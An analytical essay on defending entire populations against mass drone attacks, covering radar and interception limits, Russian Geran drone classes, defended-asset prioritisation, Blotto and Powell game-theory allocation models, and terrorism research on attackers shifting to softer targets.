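# Defending whole populations, rather than selected sites, against mass drone attack

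## What air defenses protect and what it would mean to cover a population

Air defense means stopping aircraft, missiles and drones before they reach their targets. Countries build it from radars and other sensors, weapons such as guns, missiles and jammers, and a chain of command that decides what to shoot at. Most of the weapons are placed near specific sites, such as air bases, capitals and power stations, but most people live elsewhere.

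Cheap drones have made that gap matter more. Russia launched 2,500 of them at Ukraine in a single week of May 2026, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). An attacker with that many can send some to places nobody thought important enough to protect with a missile battery. Whether a country could extend its defenses to cover everyone depends first on how those defenses work.

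### From detection to interception

A sensor must first detect the drone, then a person or a program must identify it, then a commander must assign a weapon to it, and then the weapon must bring it down. Each step has a limited range, takes time, and can handle only so many objects at once.

Air defenses rely mostly on radar to detect targets, but the Earth's curvature hides low-flying ones from distant ground radars. Even a powerful ground radar can detect a low-flying cruise missile only within about 40 km, according to Colonel Matt Strohmeyer, a US Air Force planner, in *"Homeland Cruise Missile Defense" Panel 1*, a 2022 discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The range is shorter for small drones because they reflect little radar energy and are easy to mistake for birds or swaying trees. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options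 to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* puts the dependable radar range against them at about 10 km. Other sensors detect a drone's radio link or the noise it makes, but they work less well where people live because towns are full of radio signals and noise.

Next, the defenders have to identify each object they follow as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, and a mistake can lead them to shoot down their own side. According to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff manual *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), automatic identification saves time in a crowded sky but can lead to friendly fire and attacks on civilians. When many drones and missiles arrive in one attack, a commander may accept less certain identification so that fewer get through, but this is harder to accept over the defenders' own cities than over a battlefield.

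Assigning a weapon to a target is mostly a matter of who may give the order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate permission to prepare a weapon from permission to fire it, partly so that a junior unit does not widen a war by accident. For drones and cruise missiles, permission to fire can be delegated to the short-range units. Someone still has to coordinate those units so that two don't fire at the same drone while another gets past.

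The last step, stopping the drone, has the clearest limits. CBO explains that a jammer attacking one drone's control channel must stay on it until the drone is out of action, and meanwhile cannot affect drones on other frequencies. A laser must hold its beam on one target for tens of seconds. At twenty seconds each, it can stop three drones a minute. Several interceptor missiles can be in flight at once, but the supply is limited. The template Strohmeyer presented for defending a large region against cruise missiles had 56 interceptors ready to fire.

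Saturation means sending more drones at one place than its defense can engage at once. No known design is immune to it. CBO compared five packages of equipment for protecting a military base and judged that a large enough attack could overwhelm even the most complete one.

Leakage is the share of a raid that gets past the defense. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in one week of late November 2026, Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet-powered drones and neutralized 91% of the others. That left 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones, though not all of those will have hit anything. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that a week later Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the figure for jets at 80% but still called the other 20% "a bloody awful situation for us."

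Defenders try to reduce leakage by layering weapons, so that a drone has to pass several in turn. Two layers that each stop 80% of drones would together let through only 4% if their failures were independent, which they aren't when both layers depend on the same radar.

### Three classes of drone

Russia builds the Iranian-designed Shahed under the name Geran, and Ukrainian military intelligence publishes what it learns about each model. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *GERAN-2 (Shahed-136)* (2025) covers the propeller-driven version. Rozouvan's *Ukraine's defence intelligence reveals Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 OWA UAV components* (2026) and Kyiv Post's *Russia's Jet-Powered Geran-5 Drone Can Fly 600 km/h, Carry 90 kg Warhead* report the agency's figures for two of the jets. The small drone in the table is the F5, a Ukrainian model that an operator steers by live video over a fiber-optic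 cable. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV* (2026) reports the maker's own figures for it.

| Class | Example | Speed | Range | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | F5 | not stated | 6 km | 1 kg |
| Long-range propeller drone | Geran-2 (Shahed-136) | 150–180 km/h | 1,800–2,500 km | up to 50 kg |
| Jet-powered drone | Geran-4 | up to 500 km/h | up to 450 km | 50 or 90 kg |
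| Jet-powered drone | Geran-5 | up to 600 km/h | nearly 1,000 km | 90 kg |

The F5 has a short range for its class. Fiber-optic drones at the front typically reach 15 to 25 km, and some crews work at longer distances, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). Small drones therefore threaten only what lies near the people who launch them, but a defense gets very little warning and has to be very close to whatever it protects. CBO regards traditional antiaircraft systems as unsuited to small drones. Jamming works well against radio-controlled drones but has no effect on those controlled by cable.

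A propeller-driven Shahed can reach any town in Ukraine, but it takes hours to cross the country and passes many weapons that could shoot it down. Defending against it requires a wide warning network and a great many inexpensive shots. Ukraine's main answer has been the interceptor drone, a cheap drone that destroys other drones in flight. Harasym and colleagues report that interceptor drones had brought down more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types by May 2026.

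Jet drones are largely a response to that success. Russia introduced the Geran-4 in May 2026 to counter the interceptors, according to the Ukrainian intelligence statement in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Releases Data on Russia's New 'Geran-4' Jet Drone* (2026). A faster drone leaves less time for every step of the defense. From a radar horizon 40 km away, a drone arrives in a little over thirteen minutes at 180 km/h and in less than five at 500 km/h. Russia's newest model may reach 1,000 km/h, which would leave under two and a half minutes. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*, cites a Ukrainian lawmaker who argues that the fastest drones call for missiles as well as interceptor drones. Missiles are scarcer and more expensive. The attacker gives up range for speed, however. A Geran-4 can fly at most a quarter as far as a Geran-2, so less of the country lies within its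 reach.

Jet drones are now a major part of Russia's attacks. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* that the Ukrainian Air Force still counted more propeller drones overall in August, though jets made up as much as two-thirds of some raids. Vivdych's percentages for a week in late November work out to about 1,100 jet drones and fewer than 800 others.

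A country that wanted to protect everyone would need defenses against all three classes, and those defenses overlap only partly. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that the methods armies are now developing against short-range drones are unlikely to work against longer-range ones.

### Choosing what to defend

Military planners distinguish two kinds of coverage. Point defense protects one limited place. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) gives the example of a missile unit or jammer beside an airfield. Area defense is meant to protect everything inside a wide territory, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it as a mix of fighters, long-range missiles and sensors in the air and on the ground. The difference is partly one of degree, since enough point defenses together resemble an area defense with gaps.

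There is never enough equipment to defend everything, so militaries have to rank what they protect. In the American system, the staff first draws up a critical asset list and scores each entry on criticality (how badly its loss would hurt the mission), vulnerability (how easily an enemy could damage it and how quickly it could recover), and threat (how likely an enemy is to target it). Commanders then assign the available defenses from the top down, and the entries that receive some form the ranked defended asset list. According to the US Air Force, commanders use these lists to decide where to post the army's Patriot batteries, which fire long-range missiles.

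The Joint Chiefs of Staff's sample list of assets to defend includes "population centers" in all three phases, each time below air bases. Criticality is judged by importance to the mission, so a town with no port, base or power plant scores low however many people live there. Under an older US Army manual, available through the document archive The Black Vault, civil authorities nominate nonmilitary places through a separate process, and only the highest levels of command can add them to the priorities. The list for the American homeland has been narrower still. General Glen VanHerck, who was then responsible for defending it, told senators in March 2023 that he had waited two years for a policy on what to defend. Inside Defense reported that the policy he received covered critical infrastructure inside the Department of Defense.

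"We cannot defend everything," Lieutenant General A. C. Roper told a conference in July 2022, in remarks that appear in CSIS's *Homeland Cruise Missile Defense*. Roper was deputy commander of US Northern Command and vice commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that guards the continent's airspace. He said that putting a Patriot or THAAD missile battery on every street corner would be neither feasible nor affordable, and he wanted more effort to go into warning, hardening and resilience.

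Roper was speaking about cruise missiles, and the two systems he named are among the most expensive in the American arsenal, so his argument leaves open whether thousands of cheap interceptors could defend a whole country, which Patriots cannot do. Tom Karako, who directs missile defense research at CSIS, made a similar claim the same morning, calling it "foolhardy" to try to defend everything. He added that population centers might not be the most significant target for a non-nuclear attack on the United States. That seems right if the enemy wants to stop American forces from deploying, but it is wrong if the enemy wants to hurt as many people as possible.

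Places left off the list still have passive defense, which is protection that doesn't involve shooting anything down, such as warnings, shelters, nets, and evacuation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want it everywhere, including at sites that have weapons, and they expect places without adequate weapons to rely on it more. A soft target is a place or group of people with little or no defense of its own, a definition that covers most of any country's territory.

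### Two standards of success

Whether a whole population can be defended depends a good deal on what counts as success. Under the every-site standard, a defense succeeds only if no protected place is successfully attacked. The total-loss standard instead judges a defense by how much of the whole population, or of anything else of value, it saves.

Suppose that 100 drones attack 100 towns of equal size, one drone per town, that the defense has a 95% chance of stopping any given drone, and that each drone that gets through causes 20 casualties. The raid would cause 2,000 casualties if there were no defense, but the defense lets through only five drones on average, which cause 100. A government that aimed to prevent nine-tenths of the harm would consider that a success.

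Under the every-site standard, the defense succeeds on the same night only if all 100 towns escape. The chance of that is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%, which is roughly one night in 170. To have even odds of a night when no town is hit, the defense would need to stop each drone with a probability of 99.3%.

In this example, the chance that no town is hit depends mostly on the number of towns. With ten towns and ten drones, it is 60%. The share of casualties prevented is 95% in both cases. So extending a defense of fixed quality from a few places to many makes the every-site standard steadily harder to meet but doesn't affect the total-loss standard. This calculation assumes that failures are independent. If they tend to happen together, for example because fog blinds many sites at once, nights without a hit are more common and bad nights are worse. The example is also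 generous in holding quality fixed, since covering more towns takes more equipment.

Conversely, a defense can meet the every-site standard while leaving most of the population unprotected. Suppose the government puts all its air defenses around ten of the towns and makes them impenetrable. No protected town is hit, so the defense fully meets the standard, but the other ninety towns take 1,800 of the 2,000 casualties.

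Requiring a defense to protect every site makes sense against nuclear warheads, because a single failure is a catastrophe. Against warheads of 50 or 90 kg spread over a whole population, it makes more sense to judge a defense by total losses, and this may change the best way to divide it. Much of the pessimism about defending everyone is well founded if every site must be protected, but much less settled if the measure is total losses.

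The example assumed exactly one drone per town, but a real defender cannot control how many drones each town faces. The American ranking method relies on a similar assumption, since planners have to judge how likely an enemy is to attack each place. They can do that when the enemy has a specific aim, such as closing a port or grounding an air force. It is much harder when attacking any town would serve the enemy's purpose, and harder still when the enemy can see which towns have defenses before choosing.

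## How defenders should divide resources when the attacker chooses the target

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what someone else will choose, has two main ways of modeling an attacker who chooses the target. Either both sides commit their forces without seeing what the other has done, or the defender commits first and the attacker sees the defenses before striking. Air defense involves some of each, because a missile battery beside a town is hard to hide, but a truck full of interceptor drones can move within hours of being spotted.

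### The Colonel Blotto game

The standard model of simultaneous choice is the Colonel Blotto game. The mathematician Émile Borel described it in 1921, and its name comes from a 1950 research memorandum for the US Air Force. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys the results since 1921.

The defender has a budget X, the attacker has a budget Y, and each divides it among n sites. Whoever commits more to a site takes its whole value, and in this version the defender wins ties. The budgets measure force, in units chosen so that one unit of defense cancels one unit of attack. If an attacker with a budget of 1 has 1,000 drones, a defender with a budget of 2 could stop 2,000, provided the defenses were in the right places.

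Any fixed plan does badly against an attacker who can guess it. Suppose a defender with 2 units of force protects ten equally valuable sites against an attacker with 1 unit. If the defender spreads its force evenly, each site has 0.2 units, and the attacker can take 40% of the value by sending slightly more than 0.2 units to each of four sites. The defender can hold the average loss to 25% by varying the amounts unpredictably from site to site.

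The strict game is hard to solve, and the economist Brian Roberson found the first general method for three or more equal sites and unequal budgets only in 2006. Much of the later work uses a variant called the General Lotto game, in which each side has to keep to its budget only on average. Paarporn and Marden report that the two games have nearly the same solutions once there are about ten sites.

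In the Lotto game, a defender with force X facing an attacker with force Y keeps on average a share X/(2Y) of the total value if X is less than Y, and 1 − Y/(2X) otherwise. With X = 2 and Y = 1, the defender keeps 75%. When all the sites are equally valuable, the defender draws the amount for each site at random, from zero to twice its average per site. The attacker has only half as much force, so it ignores a random half of the sites and draws amounts for the rest exactly as the defender does. It wins half of those contests, and so takes a quarter of the total value.

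Neither that reasoning nor the formula depends on n, the number of sites. A defender twice as strong as the attacker keeps 75% of the value whether it is spread over ten towns or ten thousand. Halving the loss requires doubling the defender's force, so saving 90% of the value takes five times the attacker's force, and saving 95% takes ten times.

### Protecting every site

Under the every-site standard, the attacker needs only one success, so its best plan is to put everything into one site chosen at random. The defender doesn't know which site that will be and has to be strong at all of them at once. Paarporn and Marden show that this is equivalent to facing an attacker with n times the budget, where n is the number of sites. If the defender's budget is X and the attacker's is Y, the defender's chance of protecting every site is X/(2nY) when X is less than nY, and 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise.

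| Sites | Share of value kept, X = 2, Y = 1 | Chance of protecting every site, X = 2, Y = 1 | Budget needed for a 75% chance of protecting every site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 2 |
| 10 | 75% | 10% | 20 |
| 100 | 75% | 1% | 200 |

The defender fares badly even if it must always stay within its budget, whereas the Lotto game requires this only on average. With 100 sites, its best strategy in that game is to leave every site undefended 98% of the time and defend all of them strongly the other 2%. No air force could do this, which makes the 1% figure look suspicious. But under a strict budget of 2 units, the defender can match the attacker's whole force at no more than two of the 100 sites, so an attacker who picks one site at random and sends everything there will succeed at least 98% of the time.

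Models with fixed budgets also leave out the possibility that the attacker chooses not to attack. In *Terrorism and the Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson let each side choose how much force to buy. The outcome in their model depends on two quantities: the value the defender places on keeping every site safe, and the attacker's gain from one success multiplied by the number of sites. With 100 sites, a defender who values keeping them all safe 200 times as much as the attacker values one success can deter an attack half of the time. If they value these equally, the attacker always attacks, and the defender's efforts are on average worth no more than they cost.

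As in the earlier example of 100 towns, dispersal by itself hurts the defender only under the every-site standard, where the budget needed for a given chance of success rises in proportion to the number of towns. The total-loss result is limited because it assumes that a defense can be divided into arbitrarily small pieces, and equipment such as a radar cannot be split among ten thousand towns.

### When the defender moves first

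In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) instead assumes that the defender must spend before the attacker strikes, and that the attacker then goes wherever it expects to gain the most. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, shows that the defender then has a simple optimal plan, which is to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible, without randomizing. If the attacker wants to do as much damage as it can, this means minimizing the largest loss it can inflict.

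Suppose that three towns are worth 90, 60 and 20, that the attacker will strike one of them, and that the expected loss from a strike is the town's value divided by one plus the amount spent defending it.

| Value of town | Spending from a budget of 3 | Loss if struck | Spending from a budget of 6 | Loss if struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 | 30 | 3.76 | 18.9 |
| 60 | 1 | 30 | 2.18 | 18.9 |
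| 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.06 | 18.9 |

The first half unit goes to the largest town and cuts its loss to 60. After that, the defender has to protect the two larger towns together, because if it lowered the loss in only one, the attacker would choose the other. A budget of 3 caps the loss at 30. The smallest town gets nothing until the budget passes 5.5, when the loss in each of the other two has fallen to 20. A budget of 6 caps the loss in all three at about 18.9.

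With a budget of 3, the defender should leave the smallest town undefended, because the attacker can do more harm elsewhere even after the defender has spent everything. Moving half a unit from the largest town to the smallest would raise the worst loss from 30 to 36 and protect a town the attacker had no reason to strike. Dividing the budget equally would raise the worst loss to 45, and dividing it in proportion to each town's value would raise it to about 35.

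The defended asset list also starts with the most important places at the top, but Powell's rule requires a new ranking after each step. Once the first city on the list has two batteries, an attack there may no longer do the most damage.

Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, reaches similar conclusions from a model in which the defender is unsure what the attacker wants, and applies them to American counterterrorism grants. The formula at the time guaranteed each state 0.75% of the money for state terrorism preparedness, regardless of the state's size or risk. Bier argues that such spending can be worse than wasteful, because protecting minor targets too well makes an attack on a major one more likely.

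Bier also finds that local governments that defend themselves separately tend to spend too much in total. Each town gains by being better defended than its neighbor, even if this only moves the attack next door, so each responds to the other's spending by spending more. A national government that counted everyone's losses would spend less and get a better result overall. This is a serious argument against leaving drone defense to whichever towns can afford it, though it applies less to a town whose interceptors also bring down drones headed elsewhere.

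### Many attacks at once

Bier's paper also argues that it is a "hopeless task to defend large numbers of individual assets." If there are 1,000 identical towns and one attack, each town has a one in a thousand chance of being the target. As the number of towns grows, the cost of defending each one stays the same, but the chance that its defense will be of use shrinks toward zero. Beyond some number of towns, it isn't worth defending any of them.

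That holds for a terrorist group that can manage only one attack, the case Bier had in mind, but not for a country that sends thousands of drones a week. With 1,000 drones and 1,000 towns, the expected number of drones per town is one, so a defense that would almost certainly go unused against a single attack would now be used regularly. As Kovenock and Roberson point out, most models of this type, including Powell's and Bier's, fix the number of attacks in advance, usually at one.

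The three-town example changes a good deal without that assumption. Adding nineteen towns worth 20 each makes 22 towns worth 550 in total. Against a single strike, the new towns make no difference. Cutting the worst possible loss by three-quarters, from 90 to 22.5, takes about 4.7 units, all of which go to the two largest towns. If the attacker instead strikes all 22 towns at once, cutting the total loss by three-quarters takes about 61 units, thirteen times as much, and four-fifths of that goes to the small towns that got nothing in the single-strike case.

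Some of the increase is expected, because an attacker with 22 strikes is much stronger than an attacker with one. In Blotto terms, Y has grown, so X has to grow too. But the best division of the money has also changed. A place too small to be worth defending against an enemy with one shot can be well worth defending against an enemy with enough drones to strike everywhere. With a budget of only 3 units, though, changing the division helps little. The original split of 2, 1 and 0 would leave a loss of 460 out of 550, and the best possible split would reduce it only to 455.

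### Protection that covers every site

The analysis so far assumes that money spent on one town does not protect the others. Powell also considers spending that protects every site at once, such as border defense, intelligence and operations against the attackers. Against drones, this would include a nationwide warning network and interceptors placed along the routes that drones take into the country.

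According to *Games and Terrorism* (Sandler and Siqueira, 2008), the defender in Powell's model should divide its money so that the last unit spent on shared protection brings the same benefit as the last unit spent on individual sites. The benefit of shared protection depends on how many sites the attacker can strike.

With three towns, one strike and a budget of 3, taking one unit away from the towns raises the worst loss from 30 to 37.5, so spending that unit on shared protection is worthwhile only if it reduces losses everywhere by more than 20%. With 22 towns struck at once, taking a unit away raises the smallest achievable loss only from about 455 to 474, so shared protection is worthwhile if it reduces losses by more than 4%. The more places an attacker can strike, the less any one local defense adds, and the less shared protection has to reduce losses to be the better choice.

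In *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, Haphuriwat and Bier (2011) observe that officials may find it fairly easy to choose which targets to harden, but are likely to struggle in practice to compare hardening with something as different as a lower chance of weapons crossing the border. An air force has the same trouble comparing a town's guns with a chain of radars 300 km away, because the guns have a visible effect in one place while the radars bring a small improvement in many.

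### Hiding and randomizing defenses

In the Blotto game, the defender must be unpredictable because a site with slightly too little defense is lost completely, and an attacker who knows how much defense each site has can send just enough to beat it. The defender doesn't need to be unpredictable in Powell's model, where each added unit of defense reduces the loss at a site by less than the one before, so knowing the amounts doesn't give the attacker that advantage.

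In the three-town example, the attacker gains nothing by seeing the defenses. If it couldn't see them, its best plan would be to strike the largest town 60% of the time and the middle one 40%. The defender's best split would still be 2, 1 and 0, and the expected loss would still be 30. Sandler and Siqueira list the attacker in Powell's 2007 model as unable to observe the defenses, and the rule for dividing the money in that model is the same as in the 2009 version, where the defender commits first.

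Bier argues that a defender may do better by announcing its defenses. It could always announce the allocation it would have chosen in secret, so openness cannot leave it worse off, and the announcement may steer the attacker toward a less valuable target. This works only if the defender has divided its resources sensibly, and one that has protected the wrong places has good reason to keep its allocation secret.

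The case for secrecy is much stronger when defenses come in large, indivisible units. Bier's example is air marshals, the armed guards on some passenger flights. There are too few for every flight, and a marshal cannot be split between flights, so the authorities keep secret which flights have one. Missile batteries are similar. Suppose a country has 100 equal towns and ten batteries, each able to protect one town completely. If the attacker can see the batteries, it strikes one of the 90 unprotected towns and always succeeds. If the government places the batteries at random and hides them, a single strike fails 10% of the time.

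Hiding its batteries helps a country make better use of the few it has, but the improvement is small and limited by the share of towns that have one. A battery that stays put will also reveal its position the first time it fires, so the government has to keep moving it.

Defenders also have a reason to hide weaknesses. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) describe another model of Powell's, in which only the defender knows which sites are most vulnerable. Spending heavily on a weak site would reveal the weakness, so the defender does best to spend as though it didn't know which sites were weak. A town whose surrounding hills block radar might therefore get no more funding than its neighbors, which will be hard to explain to residents.

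### Testing the assumptions

#### Equal effectiveness

The Blotto and Lotto results assume that a unit of defense is equally useful everywhere. Powell's framework doesn't require this, and it leads to the odd conclusion that a defender may need to spend more on a place when it is harder to defend. Suppose that money spent on the middle town, the one worth 60, becomes half as effective. Shifting money to the other towns would leave the middle town as the obvious target. With a budget of 3, its share instead has to rise from 1 unit to about 1.4, and the worst loss rises from 30 to 35.

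Defenses also differ in how well they work against each type of attack. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) extends the every-site game to cover these differences. It replaces sites with types of attack, so the defender fails if any one type gets through. Suppose the attacker has one unit each of two kinds of drone and the defender has four units of a single kind of defense. If the defense works equally well against both drones, the paper's formula gives the defender a 50% chance of stopping everything. If the defense is a quarter as effective against one drone, the chance falls to 22%. The attacker shifts toward the drone that the defense handles badly, and the defender has to use most of its force against that drone. Jammers facing fiber-optic drones are an extreme case.

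#### Winner-take-all contests

In a real raid, a well-defended town can still lose a building, and part of a town survives even if its defenses are overwhelmed. Suppose, then, that the two sides divide each site's value in proportion to the force they commit there. Both do best to spread their forces evenly over equally valuable sites. A defender with twice the attacker's force keeps two-thirds of the total value, compared with 75% when the side with more force at a site takes all of its value. The defender's share still doesn't depend on the number of sites.

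The defender does worse at holding every site under this rule. If the proportions are the chances of holding each site and the outcomes are independent, the attacker does best to strike everywhere. With ten sites, the defender then has a two-thirds chance of holding each one but about a 1.7% chance of holding them all ((2/3)^10). So the contrast between the two standards doesn't depend on winner-take-all contests.

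Another weakness of smooth formulas is that they let a defender buy very small amounts of protection. With a budget of 6, the smallest of the three towns received 0.06 units. If defenses came only in whole units, the best split would be 4, 2 and 0, which limits the loss to 20 but leaves that town undefended. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, assume that each additional unit of defense helps less than the one before, but acknowledge that some defenses may achieve little until spending reaches a minimum level. This fits air defense, where a launcher without a radar or a trained crew provides very little protection. Such a minimum favors fewer, stronger defenses over a thin layer everywhere.

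Zhuang and Bier also let the attacker choose how much effort to make. Better defenses may discourage the attacker by making an attack less worthwhile, or may lead the attacker to make more effort to offset the lower chance of success. This applies well to drones, since an attacker can respond to a stronger defense by sending more of them. The budget Y in the Lotto formulas then depends partly on X, so doubling the defense may reduce losses by less than half.

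#### Known values

In the simple examples, the defender knows what the attacker wants. In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier (2012) tested how much this assumption matters by dividing a budget among ten American urban areas. They inferred the attacker's preferences from rankings by two hypothetical experts. When the model included only population and expected property losses, Washington received more than San Francisco, although the first expert had ranked San Francisco higher. Adding air traffic and bridge traffic reversed the order. Because the experts were invented, the exercise is not evidence of what real attackers prefer, but it shows that a modest change in assumptions can move money from one city to another.

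A defender that doesn't know the attacker's aims can plan by considering only its own losses. With the split of 2, 1 and 0, no single strike can cause a loss of more than 30, whatever the attacker is after. But some of the spending may turn out to be useless. If the attacker cared only about the smallest town, the loss would be 20, whereas putting the whole budget there would have reduced it to 5.

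The models also apply only if the attacker reacts to defenses. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compare a strategic enemy with a threat that strikes by chance. Their defender concentrates money on the sites where it does the most good when the threat is random, but spreads it to protect whichever site is most vulnerable when the enemy is strategic. Mistaking one for the other can increase losses. A defender who was sure that the attacker would strike the largest of the three towns could spend all 3 units there and cut the loss to 22.5, but the loss would be 60 if the attacker then switched to the middle town.

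## Whether attackers have moved to softer targets in the past

In Powell's model the attacker always strikes wherever it expects to gain the most, so hardening one place sends it to another. This implies that attackers can switch targets, that they do switch when a favorite target becomes harder to hit, and that switching gets them what they want. The first claim is rarely in doubt, least of all for drones, since a drone that can reach a defended city can usually reach the towns around it. Most of the research concerns the second claim, and much of it comes from Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, two economists who studied terrorism and called the switching "substitution".

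### Metal detectors

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Until then there had been more than 16 hijackings a quarter worldwide. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler 2003) reports that the quarterly number fell almost at once by nearly 11 and stayed down.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) looked at what happened to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly counts of transnational incidents, those involving more than one country, from 1968 to 1988. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts the number of each type of attack from the recent numbers of every type, so it can detect whether one type tends to rise as another falls. For each security policy, they added a variable set at zero before the policy began and one afterward, to estimate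 how much the policy changed the number of each type of attack.

According to one estimate, metal detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but also with almost 12 more hostage-takings away from aircraft and 7 more assassinations. Those increases together exceed the fall in hijackings, though threats and incidents involving diplomats also fell. *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama article about the research, describes the substitution as one for one.

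Sandler's table of US State Department figures allows a rough check without a model. It lists 1,131 transnational attacks in the three years before 1973 and 1,121 in the three years starting in 1973. Deaths more than doubled, from 314 to 698. The attack totals are so close partly by chance, because 1972 was an unusually busy year, and the table does not link the extra deaths to airport screening. Still, the totals are about what one would expect if attackers had changed methods without attacking less often.

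CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programs, reports a pooled analysis of five studies in which tighter airport security reduced hijackings by about 6 per period and increased other attacks by about 7. The combined effect was not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the two effects cancel exactly. Four of the five studies also used data from the same two decades, so they are far from five independent tests.

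There are other explanations for the drop in hijackings. Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, found that the authorities caught every offender from 1973 to 1976, and that prison sentences from 1972 to 1974 averaged almost 30 years. More than a tenth of hijackers since mid-1971 had died in the attempt. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found that new attempts became less likely once passengers had to pass metal detectors and police checkpoints, but also that fewer hijackers tried to reach Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime. Some would-be hijackers may have given up rather than moved to other targets.

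The 1993 estimates also compare total numbers of attacks, without tracking whether particular groups switched from one kind to another. A group that kidnapped a businessman in 1974 might never have considered hijacking a plane, and the rise in kidnappings might have happened anyway. Because every major airport added screening at about the same time, there was no comparable set of unscreened airports to serve as a control.

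Metal detectors are also an imperfect parallel for air defense, because they made one method harder nearly everywhere and so led attackers to change methods. A missile battery makes one place harder to attack, but the same method is no harder to use elsewhere. A closer parallel is the hijackers who looked for a badly guarded airport, and some evidently found one. Sandler notes that the seizure of TWA flight 847 after it left Athens in June 1985, along with other hijackings, exposed the weak security there.

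### Embassies, officials and private people

The United States fortified its embassies and missions in October 1976. Attacks on American diplomatic targets then fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, according to Sandler. In their 1993 study of the same change, Enders and Sandler found a long-run fall in barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside, but a rise in assassinations. Sandler attributes the rise to attackers waiting for diplomats and officers to leave the compound.

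Embassy walls protected the building, but the people who worked in it were still exposed for part of every day, which is close to the problem with a defended asset list. The evidence that attackers shifted to softer targets is weaker here than for airports. Averaged over all the kinds of attack that researchers have examined, extra protection for embassies and diplomats has no effect distinguishable from zero. Losses outside the walls may have cancelled out gains inside them, or the measures may have done little.

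Brandt and Sandler (2010), in *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?*, studied a longer period, from the rise of modern transnational terrorism to the years when religious fundamentalists dominated it. They sorted attacks by victim into officials, the military, businesses and private parties. For each group they fitted a changepoint model, which treats attacks as random events whose underlying rate can shift abruptly, and estimates from the data how many shifts there were and when. They then matched the shifts to events such as the introduction of security barriers and the start of state sponsorship.

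They found that attackers had come to prefer businesses and ordinary people as targets. They thought this was because authorities had grown better at stopping attacks on officials and soldiers. Attackers had also come to favor people over property, whatever the type of target.

Of the terrorism studies, this one is the most relevant to undefended populations. But a changepoint model can show when a shift happened without explaining why, and Brandt and Sandler give causes besides fortification, including changes in the attackers' tastes and sponsors and a desire for more carnage. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible may choose crowds of civilians even if nobody has fortified anything. Because these changes overlapped, the shift can't show how many attacks fortification displaced.

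Evidence on whether attackers move between countries is mixed. In *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, Enders and Sandler examined the years 1968 to 2003 to see whether attacks moved to less protected countries after September 2001. They had expected a shift toward poor countries. According to the University of Alabama's summary of the paper, they found one only in attacks with American casualties, though attacks did move toward the Middle East and Asia.

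Sandler counts 480 transnational attacks on American interests from 1998 to 2000, only one of them on American soil. Sandler attributes this to American success in deflecting attacks abroad, but geography may have mattered as much, since most of the groups involved lived abroad and could find American businesses and diplomats nearby.

### Attackers who accept strong defenses

Many attackers have chosen well-guarded targets. The IRA bombed a Brighton hotel in October 1984 and narrowly missed killing the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. The September 2001 hijackers struck the Pentagon and intended another plane for the Capitol. Sandler notes that both attacks were aimed at decision makers, whereas terrorists more often attack people with no direct part in the decisions they want to influence. Embassies also remained targets despite fortification. The Heritage Foundation's *Terror Trends*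 counts diplomatic offices as 16.6% of American targets of international terrorism between 2001 and 2009, second only to businesses, a quarter of a century after the fortification program began.

An attacker who badly wants to hit a particular target may also look for a way around its defenses. Sandler describes attackers replacing metal guns with plastic ones, and grenades with bottles of flammable liquid, to get past metal detectors. Russia's jet-powered drones are a similar response to interceptor drones. A target that is well defended against one kind of attack can still be vulnerable to another. The Pentagon, for example, had guards at its doors but little to stop an airliner.

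The model Bier developed with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson can explain both the switching and the persistence, because it allows the attacker and defender to value targets differently. The attacker multiplies the value it places on each target by the chance that an attack there will succeed, and strikes the target with the highest product.

Suppose an attacker values a successful strike on a parliament building at 10 and one on an undefended town at 2, and that a strike on the town always succeeds. The parliament remains the better target until its defenses cut the chance of success below 20%. An attacker that valued the town at 9 would switch once the chance fell below 90%. The same defenses can therefore divert one attacker to the town but not another.

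The difference in values also affects how much protection is worth having. Suppose the government would lose 5 from a strike on the parliament and 8 from a strike on the town. If the parliament's defenses leave a 21% chance of success, the first attacker still strikes it, and the government's expected loss is about 1. If the government spends more on those defenses and lowers the chance to 19%, the attacker moves to the town and the loss rises to 8. In Bier's full model the change is gradual, because the government doesn't know the attacker's exact values.

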